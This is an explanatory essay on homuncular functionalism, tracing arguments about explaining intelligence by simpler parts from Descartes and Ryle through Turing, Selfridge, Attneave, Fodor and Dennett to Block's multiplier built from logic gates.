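# Homuncular functionalism: explaining intelligence by dividing it into simpler parts

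## Why an inner interpreter seems to explain nothing

Homuncular functionalism is a view in the philosophy of mind about how to explain intelligence. Its supporters hold that an intelligent system, such as a person, consists of parts that each do a simpler job than the whole. Those parts consist of parts with still simpler jobs, and so on, until the jobs at the bottom take no intelligence. A homunculus (Latin for "little man") is a part described as if it were an agent with a task, such as a recogniser or a planner.

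Figdor recounts in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy* that the word "homunculus" first referred to the tiny preformed men that Aristotelian thinkers placed in the embryo to explain where the adult came from. Seventeenth-century mechanists rejected them as useless. In psychology, too, people usually call something a homunculus to complain that an explanation has failed. Homuncular functionalists kept the word and tried to make the explanation work.

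Vision is the standard case. Light enters the eye and forms an image on the retina, and signals travel from there to the brain. If we explain how a person sees a tree by saying that these signals assemble a picture of it somewhere in the brain, and that something in there looks at the picture, we still have to explain how that inner viewer makes out a tree.

René Descartes warned against this answer in the seventeenth century. He accepted that a picture passes from the eye into the brain and still somewhat resembles the objects it came from. But in *Optics* he denied that we see by means of this resemblance, "as if there were yet other eyes within our brain". He held that the movements that make up the picture act directly on the soul, and that nature has arranged for the soul to have the right sensations. According to *Through the Eyes of Descartes*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett still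 reads him as putting a little spectator in front of an inner screen, and philosophers now call this mistake the "Cartesian theatre". The charge is a bit unfair, though Descartes did not explain further how the soul senses.

Scientists still fall back on the homunculus. *Homunculus strides again* (Nizami, 2015) collects passages in which *Spikes*, a much-cited 1997 book on how nerve cells encode information, describes a little man in the brain watching the responses of his own sensory neurons. Nizami argues that this man, taken literally, would need eyes to observe the firing, arms to isolate particular neurons, legs to get about, and a brain to coordinate all this. That brain would then need a viewer of its own. A defender of *Spikes* could reply that the book uses the homunculus mainly to ask how much an ideal observer could infer from the signals, which is a fair question even if no homunculus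 exists. Psychologists have had the same trouble with decisions as with vision. In 1980 the artificial intelligence researcher Allen Newell, quoted in *Reductionism ad absurdum* (Nizami, 2017), called banishing the homunculus a major item on his field's agenda and remarked that many models merely rename him the "executive".

The objection to the inner viewer, set out step by step, goes like this:

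1. A person can see things, and we want to know how.
2. The proposed explanation is that an agent inside the person looks at an inner image and sees what is in it.
3. To do this, the inner agent needs the same ability as the whole person.
4. Whatever explains the ability in the person must also explain it in the inner agent.
5. So the inner agent contains a second agent looking at a second image, the second contains a third, and the series has no end.
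6. A head has no room for an endless series of agents, and at no point along the series has anyone explained seeing. The explanation fails.

Step 3 is the premise that makes the series infinite. If the inner agent needs only some of the person's abilities, and the next agent needs fewer still, the series can end. Dennett later built his answer on this possibility. If someone denies step 4 and holds that the inner agent sees by some different means, then those means are the real explanation, and they could have explained how the person sees in the first place.

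### Three complaints under one name

People who dismiss an explanation as homuncular may mean that it never ends, that it is empty, or that it misuses words. A good answer to one of these objections may not answer the others.

The infinite regress is the easiest problem to fix, since a theorist can simply stipulate that there is only one inner viewer and leave how he sees unexplained. But the theory still explains nothing, because it accounts for seeing by citing more seeing. Molière makes fun of this kind of explanation in *Le Malade imaginaire*, where a sleeping potion is said to work by its "dormitive virtue", or power to cause sleep.

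Figdor doubts that repeating an activity in the parts is what makes such explanations empty. Scientists often attribute the same activity to a whole and its parts without objection. A piano string vibrates in part because its molecules vibrate. Planets rotate in part because the nuclei of their atoms do, an example she takes from the philosopher Elliott Sober. These examples show that repetition can be harmless when the question is why a particular thing rotates. They help less with the inner viewer, because the question there is what seeing consists in, and Figdor grants that repetition doesn't help explain a type of activity.

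Anthony Kenny, and later Max Bennett and Peter Hacker, argued that "see", "remember" and "decide" are words for what people and animals do, and that it makes no sense to apply them to a part of the brain. This objection would apply even if a theorist had a short, informative series of ever simpler agents.

### Ryle's regress

The argument does not depend on images. In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) used an argument of the same form against a theory of intelligent action that he called the "intellectualist legend". According to the legend, doing something intelligently always means first considering a suitable rule and then carrying it out. On this view, a chef must recite the recipe to himself before he can cook from it, a hero must listen to an inner moral command before he swims out to a drowning man, and a chess-player must run through the relevant rules and maxims before he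 can make a skilful move.

Ryle's main objection is that considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly. If every intelligent act required an earlier intelligent act of consulting a rule, that consulting would require another before it, and so on, so nobody could ever begin. In his 1945 lecture *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle 1946), he compared this to borrowing money, which no one could do if no one had any. Likewise, if each act could get its intelligence only from an earlier act, no act would be intelligent.

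The regress can start at two points, one of which is the choice of a rule. The hero knows thousands of maxims, and something must explain why he thinks of a relevant one rather than a cooking recipe or a rule of formal logic. Choosing the relevant one already takes good sense, and if good sense always comes from prior reflection, he must first reflect on how best to reflect.

The other point is how he uses the rule once he has it. A maxim is too general to fit every detail of a case, so a soldier does not become a shrewd commander just by endorsing Clausewitz's principles. In the lecture's chess example, a clever player tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and recites them correctly on demand, but he still plays stupidly because he does not think of the right maxim when he needs it or does not see how to apply it.

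Ryle found the same pattern in a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. His teacher adds the premise that if these premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts it and still does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher can go on adding premises forever. The pupil lacks the ability to infer one truth from others, and no extra truth will give him that. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes the point with an assembly manual. To follow one, a person has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use it. If that knowledge always came from instructions, using the manual would require a second manual, which would require a third, and so on without end. So people must have some skills that they exercise without instructions.

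Ryle denied that a hidden act of planning is what makes an act intelligent, though he accepted that people plan and that a chess-player may need time to think before he moves. A clown who trips on purpose, with good timing and where the children can see him, is doing one thing in a certain manner, and the audience admires the tripping, not a second performance inside his head.

How much the regress rules out depends on what counts as consulting a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* interprets "knowing that" here as considering recipes and other instructions in order to guide what one does. That is an act, and people can perform it stupidly. If a rule could govern what a system does without anyone considering the rule, the regress would never start. Ryle's reply was that a well-regulated clock keeps good time but nobody calls it intelligent, because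 an intelligent agent has to apply standards and not merely meet them. Much of the later argument over homunculi is about whether enough simple mechanisms, organised in the right way, could amount to applying a standard.

Gottfried Leibniz thought that mechanical parts could not explain perception. In a passage of 1714 that Figdor quotes, he imagined walking into a thinking machine as if into a mill and finding only parts that push one another. The psychologist B. F. Skinner wanted no inner agents in psychology, and wrote that "seeing does not imply something seen" in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Contingencies of Reinforcement*. Anyone who still wants to explain seeing by what goes on inside the head has to decide whether the parts in there perceive. If they do, their own perception seems to need the same explanation. If they don't, Leibniz's question remains of how they could have anything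 to do with perception.

### Capacities, functions and Turing's clerk

The way out that homuncular functionalists took depends on a few ideas that had little to do with little men.

A capacity is something a system can do, whether or not it is doing it at the moment. People have the capacity to recognise faces, and a car engine has the capacity to turn a shaft. The function of a part is what it contributes to a capacity of the whole. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, illustrates this with engine parts. "Valve-lifter" is a word for a function, so anything that lifts valves in the right kind of engine is a valve-lifter, whatever its shape. A camshaft, which is defined by its structure, is one kind of device that will do the job.

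We can explain some abilities of a whole by the functions of its parts. Block's example is a factory that produces refrigerators. We explain how it does this by describing what its assembly lines, workers and machines can do and how the factory fits their work together. This ordinary explanation succeeds even though no worker on the line has to be able to make a refrigerator, so step 3 of the regress is false here.

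Block distinguishes several doctrines called "functionalism". One is the policy of looking for explanations like the one about the factory. Another is the claim that a state is pain, belief or desire because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. For example, damage to the body tends to cause pain, and pain tends to cause a wish to be rid of it and a movement away from whatever is doing the damage. On this view, anything that plays this role is pain, whether it occurs in nerve tissue or in some other material. One can accept the policy without accepting the claim. Block thinks the claim has a serious weakness, because it seems conceivable that something could play the whole role and not be pain.

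The last idea is computation. Before there were electronic computers, "computer" was a job. Thousands of people in business, government and research calculated by rote, using what logicians call effective methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* defines an effective method as a finite number of exact instructions that produce a result in a finite number of steps, that a person could carry out with paper and pencil, and that demand no insight, intuition or ingenuity. A clerk can add 47 and 38 this way without knowing what a number is. He looks up 7 and 8 in a table, writes down 5 and carries 1, then looks up 4 and 3 and adds the carried 1 to get 8, which makes the answer 85.

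In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing split a clerk's work on a calculation into operations so simple that it is hard to imagine dividing them further (extracts reprinted in Epstein and Carnielli, 1989, *Turing and Post on Computability*). At each step, the clerk looks at a few squares of paper, changes at most one symbol or shifts his gaze a limited distance, and may pass into a new state of mind. The symbols he sees and his present state of mind determine what he does next.

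Turing did not take even recognition for granted. A reader can recognise a theorem at a glance if its number is short, but to check that two mentions of Theorem 157767733443477 refer to the same theorem, he has to compare the numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil. Turing also replaced the clerk's state of mind with a written note. The clerk could stop after every step and leave a note of how to go on.

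A machine can then take over from the clerk. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a digital computer as having three parts. The store replaces the clerk's paper and his book of rules, the executive unit carries out the individual operations, and the control ensures that the machine carries out its instructions in the right order. Ryle's question of who applies the rules, and by what further rule, comes up again here. Turing answers that the machine carries out its instructions in order because the control "is so constructed that this necessarily happens". The way engineers built the control makes it carry out each instruction without a further rule to consult, so the series of consultations stops there.

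That completely answers the regress for arithmetic, but other kinds of intelligence may not be like arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that Turing's thesis concerns what a human clerk can calculate by rote, and does not entail that a Turing machine could model the brain. Nobody had a rule book for seeing a tree, or for knowing which maxim fits a particular case.

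## Attneave and Fodor: the little man as a placeholder, 1959–1968

Recognising a printed letter is a small case of seeing, and it is easier to study than seeing a tree because there are only so many right answers. The computer scientist Oliver Selfridge (1959), in *Pandemonium*, proposed to divide pattern recognition among many simple parts that work at the same time. He called the parts demons. The version in Oxford University Press' *Sensation & Perception, 4e*, a textbook, recognises letters, and it goes roughly like this:

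1. A letter appears before all the feature demons at once. Each of them looks for one feature, such as a vertical stroke, and shouts if it finds it.
2. Each letter demon listens to the feature demons that matter for its own letter. The demon for R listens for a vertical stroke, a rounded belly and a slanting leg. The more of these it hears, the louder it shouts.
3. A decision demon listens to the letter demons and names the letter whose demon is shouting loudest.

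If the letter is an R, the R demon hears three calls. The P demon, which listens only for the stroke and the belly, hears two, so R wins. If the letter is a P, both demons hear two calls, so the design needs a way to break the tie. For example, the R demon could shout less loudly when nobody reports a leg.

The shouting represents the strength of a signal. In Boeree's retelling, a demon yells louder the more certain it is that others are calling it, and in a computer program that certainty can be a number. None of the demons can read. The one that finds vertical strokes has no information about letters, the R demon never looks at the paper, and the decision demon only compares volumes. The model therefore has no inner agent with the same ability as the whole person, which the regress required.

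People had been trying for some time to build a typewriter that took dictation. Selfridge did not suggest that his model could learn to do this just from hearing speech, but he did want it to improve with experience. He used separate parts partly because a collection of nearly independent units is easier to modify than a machine in which everything affects everything else at once.

### Attneave's smaller homunculus

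The psychologist Fred Attneave made the general case two years later, in "In Defense of Homunculi" (1961). Nizami quotes its main argument. If there is a homunculus, Attneave wrote, he must consist of neurons, and we get a regress "only if we try to make the homunculus do everything". Once we say that some processes happen outside him, we are just sorting the brain's functions into groups, perhaps crudely, and no regress follows.

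Attneave had already assigned much of the work of vision to machinery outside the homunculus. In a 1954 paper that Nizami also quotes, he suggested that a major function of this machinery is to remove redundancy and encode what remains more compactly, so that information is "predigested" before it reaches awareness. For example, the machinery does not need to encode every point on a blank white wall separately.

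In 1961 Attneave left the homunculus only the task of deciding. Borrowing an idea from T. H. Bullock, he proposed that for any behaviour there must be at least one neuron that "decides" whether to start it, based on activity in the receptors and in other neurons. Such a neuron does not have to analyse the scene or move the limbs, because other cells do that. There could then be as many homunculi of this kind as there are coherent patterns of behaviour.

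He even allowed homunculi inside homunculi, provided that each had an outer layer of functions that the next smaller one lacked. This condition makes the series finite. If the largest homunculus has twenty functions and each step inward removes at least one, there can be at most twenty homunculi.

But a homunculus with fewer functions is not necessarily stupider. A theorist could take away the detection of edges, the storage of memories and the control of muscles, and still have a little man who understands what he sees. The series would then end with understanding still unexplained. Attneave's deciding neuron avoids this problem if "deciding" only means firing when the input is strong enough, but his argument doesn't establish whether such neurons can together produce sensible decisions.

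Nizami thinks the defence fails because Attneave assumes the regress away. Nizami defines a homunculus as a mind that has to make sense of the brain's signals, so each one inside another must be equally capable. He asks what operates the functions that Attneave's homunculus has given up. Attneave could answer that they need no operator. The demon that finds vertical strokes, for example, works without one. Nizami is right that Attneave changed the definition, but the regress was infinite because of the old definition, which Attneave was offering a reason to drop.

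Nizami also argues that nested controllers make no sense. Suppose the second-smallest homunculus controls two functions, and the smallest, who is inside him, controls one of them. Then the second-smallest himself controls only the other. If each layer adds one function, the same is true all the way up, and even the largest homunculus controls just one function himself. Nizami takes this to refute the scheme, but Attneave's condition requires only one function for each homunculus.

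Nizami also argues that homunculi made of neurons cannot sit inside one another, because neurons cannot sit inside other neurons. Yet he himself describes an army division, whose platoons belong to companies although no soldier is inside another soldier. He denies that Attneave may replace the nested homunculi with this kind of organisation, but it is hard to see why not, since a group of neurons can include a smaller group, which is all the nesting Attneave needs.

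Nizami's last argument, that knowing cannot come from parts that know nothing, is much better. He quotes McMullen, who calls the idea of "completely stupid knowers" self-contradictory. Using more parts with smaller tasks would not help, because a small decision is still a decision. Attneave has no real answer to this. His quotation marks around "decides" suggest that he did not mean it literally, but he would still have to show how literal deciding comes from the nonliteral kind.

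### Fodor's manual for tying shoes

The philosopher Jerry Fodor wanted to defend explanations of this sort for psychology in general, but he first had to argue that psychologists may explain ordinary competence at all. Ryle had written that diagnosing our mental failures takes special research methods, while explaining what we do well often takes only good sense. In *Explanations in Psychology*, Fodor granted that Ryle had been careful to say only "often", but replied that explaining how an engine works means explaining its normal running, and that engineering schools do not offer courses in the theory of backfires. Psychologists, too, try to explain normal abilities, such as seeing the true colour of things in bad light or following two conversations at once.

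Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, opens with an account of how we tie our shoes. In this account, a little man in the head keeps a library. When someone sets about tying his shoes, the little man takes down a volume called *Tying One's Shoes* and reads the first instruction, which is to take the left free end of the lace in the left hand. He presses the button with that label on a control panel, and wheels, cogs, levers and hydraulics close the left hand on the lace. He goes on like this until he reads the word "end", and then he puts the book back.

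This looks like the kind of theory that Ryle made fun of, and the obvious complaint is that nobody has explained the little man. Fodor replied that the explanation was in the instructions, which divide tying a shoe into ordered steps and are informative whoever carries them out. The little man is only a "representative pro tem", a temporary stand-in for whatever faculties apply the information about shoes. Fodor knew of no correct theory that specified these faculties, and he thought that giving their work to a little man at least made this ignorance explicit.

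The little man can delegate parts of his work. Grasping a shoelace is complicated, so Fodor suggested that the little man might telephone a shop foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces. The foreman supervises workers with narrower jobs. One searches the incoming signals for traces of shoelace, and another flexes and contracts the fingers of the left hand. Each new level of staff replaces an unexplained ability with a list of simpler ones.

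A theory cannot keep adding little men forever, and Samet (1980), in *Tacit Knowledge*, sets out Fodor's rule for where to stop. In a finished theory, every instruction calls for an elementary operation, which is something a normal nervous system can do as a whole but not in part. Fodor compared such a theory to the flow chart of a computer program, in which each box is labelled with a problem, such as "find the lace". A psychologist solves that problem by writing instructions that mention only elementary operations and turn the box's input into its output.

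As Samet explains, the theory is true only if the person ties the shoe through the same sequence of operations as the program. Two programs could tie the same knot in different ways, and at most one would be the right theory of how a given person does it. The theory explains how a fairly small stock of operations, combined in many ways, can give a person so many abilities. It does not have to predict when anyone will tie a shoe.

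### How this answers Ryle

Ryle's regress began from the claim that a person has to consider a rule before he can act intelligently. Fodor gave up that claim with a criterion that Samet quotes. If a person knows how to do something but cannot say how, and the best simulation of his behaviour runs through a certain sequence of operations, then he knows that sequence tacitly, without being aware of it. A chef does not have to recite the recipe to himself before cooking, or be able to recite it at all.

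Fodor's evidence came from the perception of depth. The texture of a surface, such as the pebbles on a beach, looks finer the further away it is. According to the psychology of the time, people judge distance by how quickly this texture changes across the scene, without being aware of it. According to Samet, Fodor concluded that some operation in the nervous system must therefore fit the description "computing the first derivative of the texture gradient", where a first derivative is a rate of change. If so, people can be guided by rules without consciously consulting them.

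The control panel deals with Ryle's question of how anyone applies a rule once he has it. Pressing the button moves the hand because of how the cogs fit together, so no further instructions are needed. Turing's control unit had stopped the same regress in the same way.

Fodor also agreed with Ryle about what "intelligently" means. The library has pamphlets on tying shoes and speaking Latin, but none on being intelligent or on speaking Latin fluently. If there were separate instructions for speaking Latin well, there would have to be more for doing that well, and so on forever. The man who speaks Latin well does the same thing as the man who merely speaks it and follows the same pamphlet, but he does it better because he has practised.

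This avoids the regress but doesn't answer Ryle's question, which was what makes one chess-player clever and another stupid when both know the same rules and maxims. By Fodor's account the two players would own the same pamphlets, so the difference between them must come from how well their little men perform, and nobody had yet explained the little men.

Choosing the right pamphlet is another debt. It is easy when a person intends to tie his shoes and there is a book called *Tying One's Shoes*. Ryle's examples were harder, because a chess position does not come with the title of the maxim that fits it. (Fodor later came to doubt that any theory of this kind could explain how people find what is relevant among everything they know.)

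Samet accepts that the link between knowing a rule and acting on it remains unexplained, but argues that the theory is still worth having. A student who has learned the grammar of a logical notation can pick out the correctly formed formulas. If we say that he knows the rules and applies them, we replace the question of how he picks out formulas with the question of how he applies rules, which Samet calls "trading up". Everyday explanations leave the same link unexplained. We say that a man ran for the train because he knew he was late, and we keep that explanation even though we can't say how his knowledge made him run.

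That is a fair answer to the complaint that the theory is incomplete, but it leaves open when we should credit someone with knowing a rule. The philosopher Gilbert Harman, whom Samet discusses, pointed out that a cyclist keeps his balance in accordance with the principles of mechanics. We could build a model cyclist that stores those principles and calculates with them, but it seems odd to conclude that every child on a bicycle tacitly knows mechanics. A boulder obeys the law of gravity without knowing it. We can apply Fodor's criterion to the cyclist only if we can find out which operations really go on inside him, and we can't learn that from a simulation that merely reproduces his outward behavior. Samet concluded that Fodor had not given a convincing argument for the criterion.

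The general approach caught on anyway. In *Folk Psychology*, Stich and Nichols (1992) describe it as the dominant way of explaining mental abilities in cognitive science. Researchers propose that an internal body of rules or information guides what a person does, often without his awareness. Stich and Nichols call Fodor's paper perhaps the earliest philosophical account of this approach.

Nizami does not discuss Fodor, and most of his case against Attneave would not apply to Fodor. Fodor's little man stands in for faculties that nobody has specified, so it does not have to be a complete mind, even if a homunculus is traditionally defined as one. Nizami also accuses Attneave of bluffing, which would be unfair to Fodor, who said openly that he could not describe the mechanisms.

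Nizami's argument about stupid knowers does apply to Fodor. The foreman's workers search for traces of shoelace, and agents search for a purpose. Fodor's rule ends the analysis at operations of which the nervous system cannot perform just a part, but such an operation could still require intelligence. To answer Nizami, a psychologist would have to replace the worker who looks for shoelaces with parts that don't know what a shoelace is. Selfridge's feature demons suggest how that might work for a shape as simple as a lace, but in 1968 nobody had anything comparable for choosing a good maxim in chess.

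## Dennett: dividing an intelligent task into ever simpler tasks, 1971–1978

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) pointed out that a sensible person playing chess against a computer predicts its next move by crediting it with information about the board and a wish to win, then working out its best move. The player could trace the electric currents through the machine, which would work in principle but take far too long. He could also go through the program and assume that every part does its job, but by 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

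Dennett called this third method the intentional stance (the first two are the physical stance and the design stance). An intentional system is anything whose behaviour we can predict this way, whether or not it "really" has beliefs. People often use the intentional stance to predict what animals will do. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we expect it to go for the cheese.

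The prediction is good, but to make it we assume that the mouse has the sense to act on what it sees and wants. Economists make the same kind of assumption when they suppose that people know what they want and buy it as cheaply as they can. Economists can leave it to psychologists to explain how creatures come to have that much sense. Psychologists have to explain it themselves, so Dennett concluded that the intentional stance, though useful, can't be the foundation of psychology.

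### Loans of intelligence

The same assumption appears in theories of the brain. Whenever a theorist calls some event in the brain a signal, a message or a command, Dennett wrote, he "takes out a loan of intelligence". A message does nothing unless something understands it, so the theorist has implicitly added a reader. He repays the loan by explaining how the reader works without assuming another one as clever. Until then, he has put off the main question of what makes anything intelligent.

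Dennett thought that a theory's wording would show where it assumed intelligence without explaining it. Most descriptions stay true if we swap one name of a thing for another. If the cat is to the left of the mouse, and the cat is the baker's oldest pet, then the baker's oldest pet is to the left of the mouse. But the mouse can believe that the cat is to its left without believing anything about a baker. Where a theory depends on descriptions that such a swap can make false, Dennett wrote, "there a little man is concealed".

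The philosopher W. V. Quine and Skinner, two well-known critics of such language, refused to borrow at all. Quine feared that theorists could never repay the loans, and Skinner thought that what they borrowed was as worthless as a sleeping potion's "dormitive virtue" is as an explanation of why it works. Dennett replied that intentional predictions do have some content. If someone asks a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred will say thirty-five, and anyone who doubts this can test it. But we can't learn from this prediction how mathematicians work inside, since it would hold equally well for Martians who could do arithmetic.

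He also argued that Skinner relied on assumptions about what animals want and perceive without admitting it. Suppose a mouse has learned to take four steps forward and press a bar with its nose, and the experimenter then moves the bar an inch further away. If the mouse had learned a set of bodily movements, it would take four steps and jab its nose into the air. Everybody expects it to take a fifth step, because they assume that it wants food and can see where the bar is. This is a strong point against Skinner, but it also weakens Dennett's test, because Skinner's descriptions relied on a little man even though they contained no words like "believes".

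Dennett advised theorists to freely describe events in the nervous system as messages, which assumes intelligence, and then to explain that intelligence by finding mechanisms that would respond to the messages in the right way. Fodor made the same kind of assumption when he described a little man with a library.

### A committee instead of a little man

In two essays, from 1975 and 1978, Dennett described how a theory might explain the intelligence it had assumed. Both are reprinted in *Brainstorms* (Dennett, 1981). The first, "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away", begins with the rule that psychologists may not explain intelligence by means of intelligence, whether by crediting it to a wise Creator or by putting "clever homunculi at the control panels of the nervous system".

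Researchers in artificial intelligence seemed to have found a way to obey the ban. Suppose a programmer wants a computer to understand questions in English. He divides this problem into others, such as how to recognise a question, how to tell the subject from the predicate and how to ignore irrelevant readings of a sentence. He draws a flow chart with a box for each job, and in effect puts a homunculus in every box. Then he draws another flow chart for each box, with smaller and less clever homunculi in it. He continues until the homunculi only have to add, subtract, or pick the larger of two numbers when told to, and can therefore be replaced by a machine.

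In his first book, in 1969, Dennett scorned theories that replaced the little man in the brain with a committee. By 1975 he called this scorn "a big mistake", because a committee lets a theorist explain intelligence that he had previously only assumed. Dennett counted it as progress if a team of ignorant and narrow-minded homunculi could do together what the little man was supposed to do alone.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, later built a theory of the mind on this plan. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), many small "agents", none of them intelligent, produce intelligence together. When a child stacks blocks, for example, an agent called Builder relies on one called Add, which relies on Find, Get and Put.

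Dennett wrote that "if the program works", all the homunculi have gone from the theory, since a computer will not run on an unexplained ability. That is true of whatever the program actually does, but it is less clear that a program does what its maker says it does. Dennett's own example is SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for moving coloured blocks in an imaginary world and answering questions about them. Asked why it had done something, SHRDLU could answer, "Because you asked me to." A child who said this would understand something about requests, and could have said instead that he felt like it or that somebody else had told him to. SHRDLU had no alternative answers of this kind, because Winograd had written the whole sentence in advance for such questions.

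Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, describes an extreme version of this trick, a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a person could type during an hour's conversation. No machine could hold so many replies, but one that did would talk as well as a person just by looking them up. Block says it would have the intelligence of a jukebox. The machine contains no undischarged homunculi, but it doesn't explain intelligent conversation, because its programmers thought of all the replies. They fill the role of the wise Creator, which Dennett had already ruled out as an explanation.

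### Generate and test

A system that doesn't get its good ideas from a programmer has to find them itself. Dennett argued that generate-and-test, as programmers call it, is basically the only way to do this without assuming intelligence at the start. One part of the system, the generator, produces candidates, and another, the tester, keeps some and rejects the rest.

The model is natural selection. Animals vary without any plan, and those that happen to suit their surroundings have more offspring, so useful wings and eyes appear although nobody designed them. The behaviourists' Law of Effect, roughly the principle that animals repeat actions that bring a reward, works the same way. Rewards select the useful actions from many that are more or less arbitrary.

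An animal that learned only by reward would have to test every idea by acting on it, which is slow and sometimes fatal. So Dennett imagined animals with an "inner environment", meaning anything in the brain that reacts to possible actions before the animal performs them and makes some of them more likely. It might favour foolish actions or make no difference in most of these animals, but a lucky few would have one that mostly favoured sensible actions, and they would tend to survive. This explanation does not require any intelligence to begin with. Dennett described the advantage with a phrase from the philosopher Karl Popper, that our hypotheses can "die in our stead".

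Dennett went further and argued that all real learning has to involve generate-and-test:

1. When a system learns, it redesigns itself, and the information in the new design has to come from somewhere.
2. If a programmer supplies all of it, the system has not redesigned itself.
3. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, the system was built to change in this way at this time, and we have to explain who or what built it so.
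4. Otherwise something that the old design did not settle must have contributed, and as far as the old design is concerned, this contribution is an accident.
5. Accidents make a system better more often than chance only if the system can reject the bad ones. So it needs a tester.

Dennett called this argument "as intuitive as it is sketchy". It reaches its conclusion by defining generate-and-test broadly. A system counts if it responds selectively to whatever happens to reach its senses, even if nothing in it proposes ideas and rejects them. The conclusion may well be true in this broad sense, but then it explains little about how any particular person learns.

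In the narrower sense, generate-and-test is often hopeless unless the generator is already good. If every chess position allowed about thirty moves, the next four moves, two by each side, could be played in about 810,000 ways, and a program that tried them all would still look only a short way ahead. Dennett took this problem from Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, who had pointed out that a useful generator must produce mostly plausible candidates.

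This leaves the question of how the generator became so selective. Dennett answered that its selectivity was learned or inherited, and that either way it came from an earlier round of generate-and-test. A theorist can therefore explain some of the intelligence he has assumed by dividing the system into simpler parts, and some by tracing the system's history back to the first test, which was survival. That is a reasonable explanation of a bird's nest. But Ryle's clever chess-player has a generator that produces the right maxim at the right moment, and saying that he must have acquired it somehow explains little. Dennett admitted that the generators and testers people notice in their own thinking are "highly intelligent homunculi", which still have to be discharged.

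### Hume's problem

The 1978 essay "Artificial Intelligence as Philosophy and as Psychology" turns to an argument that psychology is impossible. According to this argument, we can explain what people do only by supposing that they have representations inside them, such as images, maps or ideas. But a representation represents something only to someone who can use it, and this user must understand it and have beliefs and goals of his own. So every psychology needs a homunculus, which leads to a regress.

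Dennett called this Hume's problem. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume never stated it outright, but Dennett thought Hume saw the danger and tried to avoid it by leaving out the inner user. In Hume's theory, the mind is a bundle of impressions and ideas, and each idea brings on the next by association. The ideas therefore have to do the thinking themselves, and Dennett did not see how they could.

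He argued that computer programs show how to get out of this. They contain data structures, which are organised stores of information that other parts of the program use. Each user needs to understand only a little of the data structure, and how much depends on the form of the representation. Only a very clever user could find a tree in the raw pattern of light on the retina at one instant, but a stupider user can do it if other parts have already worked on the pattern.

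A map of a city and a list of turns illustrate the difference. To get to the station with the map, a traveller has to find himself on it and plan a route. With the list, he only has to make each turn in order. But the list only works for one starting point and one destination, while he can use the map for any journey in the city. Dennett accepted the same limitation in programs, whose homunculi and messages can't be very versatile.

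Someone might object that data structures are not real representations, as maps and sentences are. Dennett replied that, if so, psychology may not need real ones, since pseudo-representations seem to be enough. This is a good reply to the argument that psychology is impossible, but it doesn't establish that people have nothing better than pseudo-representations. Dennett claimed only that artificial intelligence had found one way of solving simple cases of Hume's problem.

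### From multiplication down to switches

Block gives an example simple enough to follow down to its most basic parts, a machine that multiplies by repeated addition. It has three registers, or places to store a number. To multiply 6 by 3, we put 6 in register M and 3 in register N. Register A, which collects the answer, starts at 0.

1. The machine checks whether N holds 0. It holds 3, so the machine takes away 1, leaving 2, and adds the 6 from M to A. A now holds 6.
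2. It checks N again and finds 2. It takes away 1, leaving 1, and adds 6 to A, which makes 12.
3. It checks N, finds 1, takes away 1, leaving 0, and adds 6 to A, which makes 18.
4. It checks N, finds 0 and stops. The answer is 18.

The machine needs four parts, none of which can multiply: one that adds, one that subtracts 1, one that checks for 0 and one that sets A to 0 at the start.

We can divide the adder next. The machine writes numbers in binary, using only the digits 0 and 1, so the columns stand for ones, twos, fours, eights and sixteens instead of ones, tens and hundreds. In the last addition, 12 is 01100 and 6 is 00110. Starting from the right, the ones give 0 and the twos give 1. The fours are 1 + 1, which is 10 in binary, so the machine writes 0 and carries 1. The eights are 1 + 0 plus the carried 1, so the machine writes 0 and carries 1 again. The sixteens have only the carried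 1. The result is 10010, which is 16 + 2, or 18.

Each column needs only a very simple adder. Block builds one for two single digits out of two gates, which are devices with two inputs and one output. An exclusive-or gate gives 1 if its inputs differ and 0 otherwise. Its output is the digit to write down. An AND gate gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. Its output is the carry. If both digits are 1, the exclusive-or gate gives 0 and the AND gate gives 1, so the answer is 10.

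Block's adder has no input for a carry from the column to the right. A column that must add a carry can use two of his adders and an OR gate, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1. In the eights column, the first adder adds the digits 1 and 0 and gives 1, with no carry. The second adds this 1 to the carried 1 and gives 0, with a carry. The OR gate passes that carry to the next column.

An AND gate can consist of two switches in a row and an electromagnet. If both switches are closed, current flows and the magnet pulls a third switch closed. Otherwise the third switch stays open. The parts that subtract 1 and check for 0 can be divided into gates in much the same way.

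| Part | Example of its job | What it must "know" | What it need not "know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 6 × 3 = 18 | How to find a product | Why anyone wants one |
| Adder | 12 + 6 = 18 | How to find a sum | That the sums add up to a product |
| Column adder | 1 + 0 + 1 = 10 in binary | The sum of three digits, each 0 or 1 | Whether its column stands for ones or eights |
| Gate | 1 and 1 give 1 | Whether both inputs are 1, or whether they differ | That the inputs are digits |
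| Switch | Closes when the magnet pulls | Nothing | Anything |

The machine's ability to multiply comes from the order in which it uses its parts. As in Turing's machine, no part has to know that order.

The example also solves a tiny case of Hume's problem. The 3 in register N represents the number of additions still to do, and the machine uses it correctly by going round the loop three times. Nothing in the machine has to understand the number three, and the part that checks for 0 responds to 3 and 300 in the same way.

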